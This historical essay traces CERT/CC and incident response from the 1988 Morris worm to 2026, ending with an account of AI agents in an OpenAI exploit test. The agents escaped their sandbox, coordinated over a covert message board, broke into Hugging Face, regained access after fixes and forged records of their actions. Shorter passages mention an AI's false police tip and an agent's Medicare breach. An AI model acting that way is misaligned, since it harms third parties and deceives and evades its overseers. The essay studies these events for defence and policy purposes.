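GAO reached a similar conclusion on 12 June 1989. Its auditors supported CERT and the other new emergency centres, but found that the internet still had no security "focal point", a body that could set policy for the whole internet and coordinate the many organisations involved. CERT could make recommendations, but its officials knew that sites would follow them only if CERT earned their confidence.

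The auditors said such a body could, for example, develop a policy on repairing software flaws. Half a million users needed these repairs, and individual sites and networks had been handling them as each saw fit. The body could also keep the new emergency teams from duplicating one another's work. The Energy Department had begun setting up its own team at Livermore in February, and others were to follow.

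GAO recommended that the President's Science Advisor bring together a group from the agencies that funded the internet's research networks, rather than giving the job to NIST, the NSA or DARPA. The advisor headed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was already coordinating plans for a faster successor to the internet called the National Research Network. The group would become part of whatever organisation ran that network and would find ways to involve users, manufacturers, NIST and the NSA.

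The choice of the funding agencies was sensible because they had some influence over universities that NIST and the NSA lacked. An agency that paid for a campus's connection could, in principle, require the campus to look after its machines. GAO did not propose such a requirement. It asked the group to provide "policy, direction, and coordination" but did not say what should happen to a site or manufacturer that ignored the group. CERT would therefore still have lacked some authority even if the White House had accepted the proposal in full.

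GAO's testimony of 20 July 1989, *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks*, again called for an interagency group. Meanwhile, the number of separate teams grew. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) describes two that followed CERT. The Defense Communications Agency set up a Security Coordination Center at SRI for users of its unclassified networks, because MILNET still had no central office for distributing fixes. The Energy Department's team at Livermore covered more than 100,000 computers at over 70 sites, some of them classified.

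This was close to the federation that Druffel and DARPA had planned, and it left the teams to coordinate among themselves. NIST helped CERT/CC hold workshops for them starting in the summer of 1989. According to Slayton and Clarke, CERT/CC and ten other teams formed a group in 1990 to improve their cooperation, and nine of the eleven members were American government agencies. The National Research Council noted in 1991 that none of the new response teams it described had yet faced an emergency as large as the worm.

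## How CERT/CC worked, and where it fell short

Most of the trouble reported to CERT/CC in its first years came from intruders who broke into machines without using a worm. According to Bridge, most incidents resulted from weak passwords or known flaws that a site had not fixed. CERT/CC sometimes told a site about an intruder before the site's administrators had noticed.

### From the hotline to the advisory

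*Computer Emergency Response* (1990), by Richard Pethia and Kenneth van Wyk, described how CERT/CC handled its cases. Pethia ran the centre, and van Wyk had joined its technical staff in 1989. They thought any response team needed a telephone answered at all hours and a mailbox read at least during business hours.

When an administrator reported a break-in, CERT/CC first helped work out how the intruder got in, usually by explaining which signs to look for. It then helped fix that security hole and other common ones, and search for back doors, the hidden entrances that intruders leave for later use. If the intruder had come from another site or moved on to one, CERT/CC contacted that site too, but identified the first site only with permission.

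CERT/CC passed reports of intrusions to the other sites involved, which had been nobody's job in November 1988. When the University of Chicago reported intrusions, for example, CERT/CC contacted administrators at Pennsylvania State University, and two Penn State students eventually faced charges.

A report of a new flaw followed a different path:

1. The staff checked that the flaw was real.
2. They told the affected manufacturers how urgent it was: whether intruders were already using the flaw, how many people knew of it, and whether an attacker needed an account on the machine.
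3. The manufacturers generally supplied a repair or a way to avoid the problem. Many sent an early version that CERT/CC could show to selected outside programmers.
4. CERT/CC drafted an advisory, and manufacturers, other response teams or outside experts reviewed it.
5. When the reviewers had accepted the draft, CERT/CC sent it to a mailing list and a Usenet newsgroup.

The outside review in step 3 might have caught the hole in Keith Bostic's first sendmail patch, which he corrected five hours after posting. But review would have taken time, and on the night of the worm administrators were probably better off getting a flawed patch at 5:54 am than waiting until noon for a perfect one. Step 5 carried a greater risk of delay, because a manufacturer slow to approve the wording could hold up the warning for everyone else.

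CERT/CC kept its records of flaws and break-ins on a computer with no network connection. An intruder who stole them would have had a list of unrepaired flaws and of sites with weak defences.

The centre also checked rumours, as DARPA's staff had wanted since the virus hoax of May 1988. On 19 March 1990 the *New York Times* described a program that was collecting passwords around the internet, and some news agencies called it a virus. CERT/CC issued an advisory the same day. The centre had no hard evidence of such a program, but it knew of an intruder who had broken into several systems and made several dozen more attempts the previous Thursday and Friday.

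The advisory listed 14 weaknesses for administrators to check, including the fingerd hole that the Morris worm had used. Bostic had published a fix for that hole more than 16 months earlier, but intruders still found the hole worth trying.

### Who answered the telephone

DARPA had planned a team of more than 100 outside experts across the country, who would carry on with their normal work between emergencies. The agency described this plan in answers to reporters in December 1988, which Phreak_Accident reprinted in *Phrack World News*, a column in a hackers' magazine. Phreak_Accident, who had a low opinion of anything the government ran, added that the government was paying six salaries to keep the hotline open.

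Organising the volunteers took time. In June 1989 DeHart was still inviting people to a meeting in Baltimore to comment on the idea of "CERT Associates", experts who would help when problems occurred. By March 1990 CERT/CC and its partner teams had more than 600 contacts, according to Bridge, but these included officials and people in industry as well as programmers.

Meanwhile, CERT/CC needed people to answer the telephone. According to Slayton and Clarke, Pethia had found four people at the SEI to work part-time by the end of the first week. One was Mark Zajicek, an electrical engineer already working for him, who took down callers' information and passed it to colleagues with the right technical knowledge. Georgia Killcrece, Pethia's administrative assistant, saw what this involved, said "hell, I can do that", and joined in. She later became a leader in helping other teams to start.

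Van Wyk, who arrived in June 1989, brought more experience. He had worked at Lehigh University's computing centre and started a mailing list on viruses seven months before the worm. Spafford, an active member of that list, helped recruit him.

Few callers knew the staff, so they had to trust the office itself. Slayton and Clarke trace how such offices came to depend on written procedures and training. A handbook for response teams that CERT/CC published in December 1998 described technical experience as "a desirable attribute" in staff, but ranked the ability to follow procedures and deal professionally with callers as far more important.

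The CERT Coordination Center had different work to do from the experts who analyzed the worm in a night, so this was not a decline. Volunteers with other jobs could not have done all of that work, as the figures the center published for its first years show.

| Year | Incidents reported | Mail messages received | Hotline calls received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 (December) | 6 | 539 | Not counted |
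| 1989 | 132 | 2,867 | Not counted |
| 1990 | 252 | 4,448 | Not counted |
| 1991 | 406 | 9,629 | Not counted |
| 1992 | 773 | 14,463 | 1,995 |
| 1993 | 1,334 | 21,267 | 2,282 |
| 1994 | 2,341 | 29,580 | 3,664 |
| 1995 | 2,412 | 32,084 | 3,428 |

CERT/CC's mail rose from about eight messages a day in 1989 to 88 a day in 1995, when its hotline also took more than nine calls a day. A professor with classes to teach could help with one emergency a year, but could hardly handle that many messages and calls every day.

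CERT/CC's incident figures are a better measure of its workload than of crime. One incident could involve a single site or thousands, and could last more than a year. The number of incidents barely rose in 1995, partly because newer teams were taking some of the reports and partly because CERT/CC's staff had become better at recognising when several reports were the work of one intruder.

The number of reported incidents later rose to 21,756 in 2000 and 137,529 in 2003. CERT/CC then stopped publishing the totals. In a statement preserved in CDRinfo's *CERT/CC Statistics 1988-2004*, it explained that automated tools had made attacks so common that counting reports revealed little about the attacks' scope or effect.

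### The WANK worm

The new response teams faced an early test on NASA's Space Physics Analysis Network (SPAN), which linked researchers at NASA, universities and the Energy Department. The Morris worm could not have run on most of SPAN's computers, which used Digital Equipment Corporation's (DEC) VMS operating system and communicated by a set of rules called DECnet.

One worm had already spread on SPAN. Sisson (1989) reports that a program released from a Swiss university three days before Christmas 1988 reached an estimated 6,000 computers, though only a small percentage of them ran it. NASA's staff detected it within ten minutes. The worm sent Christmas greetings and did no lasting damage.

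On Monday 16 October 1989, a second worm was changing the greeting on SPAN computers to "Worms Against Nuclear Killers", with the initials WANK in large letters. Protesters were trying to stop NASA from launching Galileo, a space probe with a nuclear power source, and officials suspected the worm was connected to the protests.

The worm picked computers at random, obtained lists of their users and tried each account's name as its password. If it reached an account with special privileges, it blocked mail to the system manager and staged a fake deletion of users' files. It also added code to command files that would reopen a maintenance account called FIELD with a known password. Killing the worm did not make a machine safe, because anyone who ran one of those files might reopen the account.

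#### Two men in the right place

CERT/CC specialised in Unix, as did most of the Energy Department's team at Livermore, the Computer Incident Advisory Capability (CIAC). Unix expertise was not much use against a VMS worm. According to Suelette Dreyfus's *Underground* (1997), a history of hacking, CIAC telephoned Kevin Oberman early that morning. He managed the engineering department's network at Livermore and had a reputation for knowing VMS security. At NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, the SPAN office borrowed John McMahon, a network manager who had fought the Christmas worm.

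Oberman had an analysis ready by 3:30 pm Pacific time. It included a short program that blocked the worm by imitating it. A new copy of the worm quit if it found a process whose name began with "NETW_", so Oberman's program kept a harmless process called NETW_BLOCK running. Morris had guarded against this kind of decoy by making one copy in seven ignore other copies, but the WANK worm had no such safeguard. The decoy worked only briefly, because on 30 October CIAC reported a modified worm whose process names began with "OILZ_" instead.

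SPAN notified CERT/CC on the 16th. CERT/CC's advisory consisted largely of Oberman's analysis, with a warning to check every command file and a telephone number for help (CERT Coordination Center, 1989). DARPA had designed the centre to do this work. It did not need its own VMS expert if it could find one elsewhere and send his findings to people who had never heard of him.

#### Mistakes under pressure

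Oberman and McMahon each started work without knowing about the other, much as the programmers at Berkeley and MIT had duplicated each other's efforts. McMahon thought there were three versions of the worm, while Oberman thought there was one that changed as it spread. Slayton and Clarke write that small errors at different sites kept people from seeing that they were all studying the same worm. They add that responders later thought a way to share information "among trusted individuals" would have saved time.

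Some of the errors appear in the teams' notices. CIAC's *Tools available to check the spread of the "WANK" Worm* (20 October 1989) corrected the name of the account the worm mailed passwords to. It also quoted McMahon's finding that the worm did not create a file called W.COM, so any defence that relied on that name would fail. But further down, it quoted SPAN's security manager, Ron Tencati, who listed W.COM among the worm's files.

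The most damaging error was the belief that the worm erased data. One manager refused to believe McMahon's assurance that the deletions were fake, and wiped his own system to remove the worm. The SPAN team never confirmed that his machine had been infected.

The false report also reached the Defense Department. The DDN Security Coordination Center's *W.COM ("WANK") Worm on SPAN Network* (1989) records that network managers blocked traffic between MILNET and the rest of the internet, and planned to restore it by 5 pm on Tuesday. The worm could not infect MILNET because MILNET did not use DECnet. The department had learned to close its mailbridges sooner than in 1988, when it acted too late to keep the Morris worm out, but the decision still depended on somebody knowing how the worm travelled.

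#### The missing telephone numbers

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory disconnected from SPAN. Because it was one of the network's five routing centres, about a dozen smaller sites lost their connection too. Tencati could not order the laboratory to stay on the network, and his office then had to deal with the disconnected sites by telephone.

The office often did not know whom to call, because its contact details were out of date and some NASA centres had attached computers without telling anyone. A manager who once tried to map the network set off many alarms and was quietly advised not to do it again. When callers reported a problem "here", McMahon sometimes had to ask where they were.

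The Energy Department was better prepared. CIAC's notice of 30 October went to more than 100 named people at the department's sites and contractors. McMahon called the department about every three hours, and the two groups read each other lists of infected computers by telephone. Personal acquaintance still mattered a great deal nearly a year after CERT/CC opened, and NASA's staff also got help from DEC engineers they had met through a users' society.

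By 20 October, CIAC estimated that the worm had infected 60 to 70 systems. Pethia and van Wyk later wrote that it had affected hundreds, perhaps because they included machines it had attacked without getting in. On 30 October, CIAC's *Information about a new version of the "WANK" worm* (1989) reported that the OILZ version had attacked over 60 sites.

A machine was immune if its managers had closed two DECnet settings and no user had an account name as a password. Pethia and van Wyk quote a press report saying that sites should have closed these holes "months ago", after the Christmas worm. The teams distributed a diagnosis and a defence within days, but they could not make managers act on the earlier warning.

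### Why one team was not enough

The WANK worm supported DARPA's view that no single organisation could know every type of computer. Pethia and van Wyk added that no single team could suit every kind of user, because methods that worked for internet researchers would probably fail in banks or the armed forces, which had different rules and habits. They proposed that some teams serve groups of users, while others specialise in a technology such as IBM mainframes. In an emergency, the specialists would look for a solution and the other teams would keep their users informed. CERT/CC did both jobs, serving internet researchers and specialising in Unix.

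The Energy Department and the Defense Data Network had set up similar teams, but their services differed. The National Research Council said all the new teams gave 24-hour service, but the Defense Data Network's own bulletin on the WANK worm listed its centre's hours as 7 am to 5 pm Pacific time. For technical help, the bulletin referred readers to CERT/CC, which answered at night.

The first workshop for the teams, in the summer of 1989, drew 79 registrations, according to Slayton and Clarke. Registrants came from companies such as IBM and AT&T and from military, intelligence and police agencies. The next year, the teams formed a group called the "CERT System", whose only foreign member was the French part of SPAN.

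The name suggested a network run from Pittsburgh, so in 1992 the members changed it to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST. An applicant needed a nomination from a member and the approval of two-thirds of the steering committee. It also had to explain whom it served, how to reach it and how it could communicate securely. These rules gave teams some basis for trusting colleagues they had never met. They also gave them a current list of contacts, which the SPAN office had lacked.

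FIRST had 21 teams when NIST announced it publicly in March 1993, five of them European and the rest American. Australia's team began work the same month, after intruders at three Australian universities had attacked government sites in America and Europe. NASA subsidised Australia's network connection, so the universities feared losing money if they could not stop such attacks. The Australian government refused to fund a team, but the universities started one anyway.

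By September 1996 FIRST had 59 members, and commercial companies had become the largest group. Some members worried that firms would hesitate to share information with competitors. European teams also wanted closer cooperation than an American-dominated forum could offer, but they disagreed about how much a central office should do. A joint European centre, EuroCERT, opened in 1997 and closed two years later. In 2000 European teams began using a paid service to check whether new teams followed agreed practices. Andrew Cormack, who ran the British universities' team, wondered whether trust could extend beyond regional groups.

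### The dispute over disclosure

The most persistent criticism of CERT/CC was that it kept flaws private. In June 1996 Pethia told a Senate subcommittee that, unless there was a major threat, the centre published nothing about a flaw until there was a repair or workaround with instructions for installing it. He argued that intruders shared discoveries quickly and wrote programs to exploit them, while overworked administrators struggled to keep up with security news. If both groups learned of a flaw on the same day, the intruders would usually act first.

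The argument for secrecy is strongest when only CERT/CC and the person who found the flaw know about it. Pethia and van Wyk conceded in 1990 that secrecy did not work once intruders had learned of a weakness. At that point, it withheld the information only from administrators, who could often have protected their machines without a patch, for example by turning off the vulnerable program, as they had done with fingerd in 1988.

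Secrecy also made it easier for manufacturers to postpone repairs, because customers were unlikely to demand fixes for flaws they had never heard of. Pethia himself told the senators that he saw no evidence of improvement in the security of most products, and that manufacturers would go on putting speed to market first until customers demanded safer ones.

Impatient programmers began to publish flaws themselves. The best-known forum was the Bugtraq mailing list, founded in 1993, where subscribers posted full details, sometimes with working attack code. Publishing a flaw could force a manufacturer to respond within days, but it also helped intruders who could not have found the flaw on their own.

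CERT/CC's advisory record explains some of the frustration. By Pethia's figures, people reported an average of 35 new flaws each quarter in 1995, or about 140 in the year. The centre issued 18 advisories. Some of the reports may have been duplicates or trivial, but administrators could not tell what the other 120 or so contained. According to eWeek, the centre published advisories on 4 percent of the flaws it logged in 2000. The next year it published notes on 13 percent, though an advisory and a note may not be the same thing.

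In October 2000 CERT/CC adopted a policy of normally publishing a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the manufacturer had a repair. It could move the date if, for instance, intruders were already using the flaw. The deadline was shorter than the six to nine months that GAO had found between some manufacturers' releases in 1989, but it still gave manufacturers with many versions to patch some time for testing.

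The deadline was a sensible compromise because it kept the benefit of a private period but stopped manufacturers from extending it by doing nothing. CERT/CC still preferred to publish when a repair was ready, as IT World Canada reported in 2002. The deadline did not satisfy critics who thought users had a right to know at once, and an intruder who already knew of the flaw could use it for six weeks.

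### When a worm outruns its opponents

All these procedures took hours or days. Whether that was fast enough depended on how quickly a worm spread. Early in an outbreak, when there are still plenty of vulnerable machines to find, the number of infected hosts tends to double at regular intervals. If that interval is T, the time a worm needs to grow from n hosts to N is roughly:

T × log₂(N/n)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. Growing from 100 hosts to 3,200, for instance, takes five.

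David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues published the best-known measurements of how fast such worms spread in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes and infected about 359,000 hosts in under 14 hours. Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute. It infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 hosts in total.

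Nobody measured the Morris worm's doubling time, but estimates from 1988 allow a rough comparison. If the worm started from one host at 5 pm, it needed ten doublings to reach 1,000. Scherlis thought it reached that number by midnight, which gives a doubling time of 42 minutes. Clifford Stoll's estimate of 4 am gives 66 minutes.

| Worm | Doubling time | Hosts infected | Calculated time from 100 hosts to that total |
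|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | 42 to 66 minutes | 3,000, the top of one estimate | 3.4 to 5.4 hours |
| Code Red, 2001 | 37 minutes | 359,000 | 7.3 hours |
| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | 75,000 | 81 seconds |

The figures in the last column are minimums, because growth slows as a worm runs out of new machines to infect. Slammer also slowed because its own traffic filled the network.

In 1988 the first general warning came about five and a half hours after the first sightings of the worm, and the first patch about nine hours after those sightings. If people had noticed Code Red when it had infected 100 hosts, a response at that pace would have produced a warning before the worm finished spreading, but no patch until afterwards. A standing team with a telephone list could reasonably hope to save several hours. With infections doubling every 37 minutes, each hour saved cuts the number of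 infected hosts by about two-thirds.

Having the best experts in the world would not have helped CERT/CC against Slammer, because the 81 seconds would have passed before a caller had finished describing the problem. Even if someone had recognised the first infected host, the worm needed only about 16 doublings, or two minutes and 18 seconds, to reach 75,000 hosts.

By the same formula, a worm that can infect 75,000 hosts has between nine and ten doublings left when it reaches 100. If responders need an hour to agree on a defence and get most sites to apply it, they will be too late to stop any worm that doubles faster than about every six minutes. An hour is optimistic, given that when the Melissa virus spread by email in March 1999, FIRST took almost four days to collect reports from its members and summarize the virus's activity worldwide, according to Slayton and Clarke.

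Sites could still have protected themselves from both worms in advance. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw Code Red exploited about a month before that worm struck, and one for the flaw Slammer exploited about six months before. Code Red stopped spreading after 19 July and resumed on 1 August, so sites had a second chance to install the patch, and CERT/CC joined Microsoft and government agencies in urging people to do so. Slammer had no such pause, so only defences that sites already had in place, or that worked automatically, could limit it.

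### Spafford's verdict and CERT/CC's later role

In 2003, fifteen years after analysing the Morris worm, Spafford argued that computer professionals had failed to learn from it. The worm had exploited buffer overflows, unsafe default settings and misplaced trust between machines, all of which were still common. More than a quarter of newly reported flaws were buffer overflows, the kind of mistake that had let the worm in through fingerd. Manufacturers still shipped products with unnecessary services switched on to avoid calls from confused customers, much the same reason they had left sendmail's debugging option enabled.

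He thought the internet had become easier to attack in some ways. Its computers were more alike than in 1988, so one flaw exposed more of them, and most of their owners had little or no training in running them. He also worried that responders were coming to rely on mobile telephones and internet calls, which could fail in the same emergency as the network.

Spafford called CERT/CC's effect on incident response "questionable" and had seen little sign of it during several recent worms. CERT/CC announced flaws weeks or months after the mailing lists did, if at all, and paying customers might hear of them before the public did. He believed the events of 1988 had shown the value of many people working together, and that a single centre was the wrong model.

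The criticism of slow announcements was fair, and the 45-day deadline had only partly fixed the problem. His other main evidence is less damaging to CERT/CC. Intruders regularly broke into sites through flaws for which patches had existed for months, and he concluded that the notices were not reaching enough people. But many administrators may have seen a notice and not acted on it, and a faster advisory would not have helped them. Pethia had told the Senate in 1996 that installing patches could be too complex or time-consuming for a site's staff, and that managers gave security too low a priority.

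CERT/CC was also less of a single centre than Spafford implied, since it had helped build a forum of independent teams. His complaint applied better to the government's new plan. In 2003 the Department of Homeland Security announced a partnership with CERT/CC to create a national response capability, US-CERT. Spafford doubted the old model was worth extending and pointed out that the internet was not only American.

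US-CERT took over much of the work of warning the public. The Software Engineering Institute's *1989 CERT Advisories* explains that CERT/CC's advisories became part of the US-CERT alert system and the institute keeps the old ones for historical purposes. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, later absorbed US-CERT.

In 2025–26 CERT/CC is still at the SEI in Pittsburgh, which remains a research centre sponsored by the Defense Department. CISA sponsors CERT/CC's work on software flaws. CERT/CC now mainly coordinates disclosure. It receives reports of flaws, brings the finder and the affected manufacturers together on a shared website, and publishes notes on the results, normally after 45 days. The institute has also added a team for incidents involving AI systems.

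## What the 1988 functions look like for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions on computers with little step-by-step human direction. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had told them to attack practice targets inside a closed test. The response required the same jobs as in 1988: noticing the attack, warning people, isolating the source, working out what had happened, making repairs and coordinating the effort. Volunteers did most of those jobs in 1988, when anyone with an infected machine could study the worm. In 2026 the work fell mainly to employees of two companies, and OpenAI held most of the evidence.

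### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment whose only intended link to the outside was an internal service for downloading software packages. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent caused most of the trouble, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

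Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. Stuck agents used the package service as a message board and reached the internet through it. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. They used login credentials that people had left exposed online and previously unknown software flaws to take control of some of the company's servers and copy some private data.

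Most of the agents had already obtained the correct string by cheating. They kept going because they expected the scoring program to check how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; at about this time a team at OpenAI sees some of the messages and forbidden access |
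| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym test; they let it continue |
| 4 to 6 July | The agents' traffic knocks out the package service, and OpenAI rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
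| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its part public |

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records: two from METR, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for answers.

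The agents did not copy themselves, so they were not a worm in the 1988 sense. OpenAI had started all of them, and the attack faded when many of their runs ended early on 12 July. Information did spread between them, because an agent that found a working credential could post it for hundreds of others. Each copy of Morris's worm kept its own list of infected machines and never shared it. The agents also divided up the work, and METR estimates that one of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during the periods when it was active. Of 533 agents that METR looked at, all of which had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined in, even though agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

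### Noticing the attack

The worm was noticed in 1988 because it overloaded computers, and an overload nearly exposed the agents too. After the package service failed on 4 July, OpenAI's staff found signs that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. But the people leading the response did not know the significance of the message board, although another team had seen agents using it in late May. Edward Wang's explanation of the fingerd attack had gone unused at Berkeley in much the same way.

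The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, was a better chance to stop the agents. The responders recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could go on. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

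Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to software that uses a language model to sort real threats from routine alerts. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, six days before the alert that finally led OpenAI to the explanation.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. SRI's researchers similarly judged in 1988 that an improved version of their intrusion detector would have caught the worm. But OpenAI had already adjusted its monitoring to find the behaviour in this incident, so its claim is little evidence of how well the system would catch something unfamiliar. The method also depends on agents continuing to write down what they are doing.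 METR found that many agents were keen to falsify the record of their actions but apparently uninterested in disguising their reasoning.

### Telling the people affected

Hugging Face told the public and the police about the intrusion, but it could not tell the one company able to stop the agents, because it did not know whose model they were using. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company realised that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

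They made the connection three days later, partly by accident. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so while dealing with its own intruder, a reply the programmer Simon Willison highlighted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Hugging Face's investigators had also found the internet name of OpenAI's package service.

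OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days after the break-in began, but on the same day it found the connection, and went public the next day. A rule requiring companies to report incidents promptly after discovering them would therefore have saved very little time in this case, though earlier detection could have saved much more.

Affected organisations waited much longer to hear about two other incidents in 2026. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

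In July, one of Anthropic's Claude models submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police had called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had little chance of finding out for themselves, because one false message on a public form looks much like any other. In 1988, staff at a badly infected site could at least notice that their machine had slowed down.

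### Switching off a model

Hugging Face protected only itself by shutting the agents out. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's internal networks and gained administrator control of a group of research computers. A site that left the internet in 1988 also protected only itself, because leaving did not stop infected machines elsewhere.

OpenAI could turn off the source, which nobody could do in 1988. It began stopping the tests soon after the alert of 19 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family and had locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. But it found and shut down one more version on 29 July, so finding every copy on its own computers took nine or ten days.

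This was still far easier than removing the worm, which required administrators to kill the copies on thousands of machines. Closing the mailbridges, the broadest shutoff available at the time, did not stop the copies already running.

A developer loses this advantage once it publishes a model's weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to be as capable as its research model soon. If someone ran such a model and its agents misbehaved, responders would have to find that person or the computers running it. Meanwhile, everyone else would have to defend their own machines, much as administrators did in 1988. Responders might have fewer places to search, because a large model needs far more computing power than the worm did, but they would need help from the computers'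 owners.

### Reading records instead of code

Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because the log contained real attack commands and their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers. It reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A model with downloadable weights cannot be recalled once released, but the same openness helped the defenders here. Hugging Face advised others to choose and test such a model before an emergency. Participants in the 1988 post-mortem had wanted something similar, a common set of analysis tools.

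The log could show what the intruders had done at Hugging Face, but learning why required OpenAI's records. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning.

In 1988 programmers could decompile the worm and check the result against the captured program. Nobody can do this with a large AI model, because training sets its weights by repeated adjustment and there is no readable source code to recover. Investigators have to infer a model's tendencies from what it does and writes. METR could not run its own experiments on the main model involved, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

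The records also had gaps and forgeries. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained a faked action, in which the record showed one command while the agent ran another. All the examples METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were so long that METR handed much of the reading to AI systems it called "often-unreliable". By comparison, Morris's disguise of the worm's text delayed the MIT programmers only briefly.

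The Berkeley and MIT teams read the worm's code largely to learn whether it would do something worse later. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the equivalent question of whether the agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances. It also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, or how well the company had investigated. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that METR had done a good job but had barely discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures".

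METR's findings may still be right despite these limits. The team took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and OpenAI twice invited it back to fill gaps in the data. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But outsiders could examine only what OpenAI chose to show them, whereas in 1988 staff at any infected site could capture the worm and publish what they found.

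### Why retraining is not a patch

Part of the repair work would have been familiar to Keith Bostic. Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. OpenAI reported flaws in the package service to its maker, JFrog, and the two companies tested the patches together. These repairs protect a system against the same method, whether a person, a worm or an agent uses it.

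OpenAI put the rebuilt package service online on 6 July, and within two days agents found another way through it to the internet. In 1988, the worm similarly reinfected machines with a repaired sendmail by getting in through fingerd. But the worm could use only the methods of attack that Morris had built into it, so programmers could list them all, whereas an agent can look for methods that nobody has listed.

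On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator control. Responders needed to clear out the agents' messages and files, just as administrators in 1988 had to delete queued mail that carried the worm.

The model's tendency to behave this way was harder to fix. Rebuilding the package service erased the first message board, but OpenAI had trained the research model while that board existed, and its agents soon made another. OpenAI found that this kind of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that patching alone is not enough for AI systems, whose behaviour can change in use. It also warns that their opacity makes causes hard to find and fixes hard to apply.

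Retraining can make a behaviour rarer, but nobody can point to the line that caused it and confirm that it is gone. Developers have to run the model many times and see what happens. Suppose retraining reduced some dangerous behaviour to one run in 10,000. A test of 1,000 runs would probably miss it:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

Suppose one agent in 10,000 misbehaves. A developer who tested 1,000 agents would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the developer then launched 30,000 agents, it should expect about three to misbehave, and the chance of at least one would be about 95 percent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. One of them set up the main message board, and about 1,200 used it, so a rare failure in one agent can matter a great deal when others can copy it.

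OpenAI shelved the research model rather than correcting it. For later models, it plans changes to training, tighter limits on network access and faster alarms. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work. That rule addresses the decision of 27 June more directly than any retraining could.

### The standing arrangements

In July 2026 the two companies coordinated the response largely between themselves, with help from outside security specialists. Several public bodies and rules now cover parts of the work.

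| Arrangement | Position | Powers | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Incident Response Team | Operating | Analysis, research and help with incidents; it is not a regulator | The Software Engineering Institute |
| US information-sharing centre for AI | Still under discussion in February 2026 | To circulate information about threats | Three federal offices were to set it up |
| EU AI Act | In force since 2024 | Binding duties on makers of the most powerful models, including incident reporting | The European Union |
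| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
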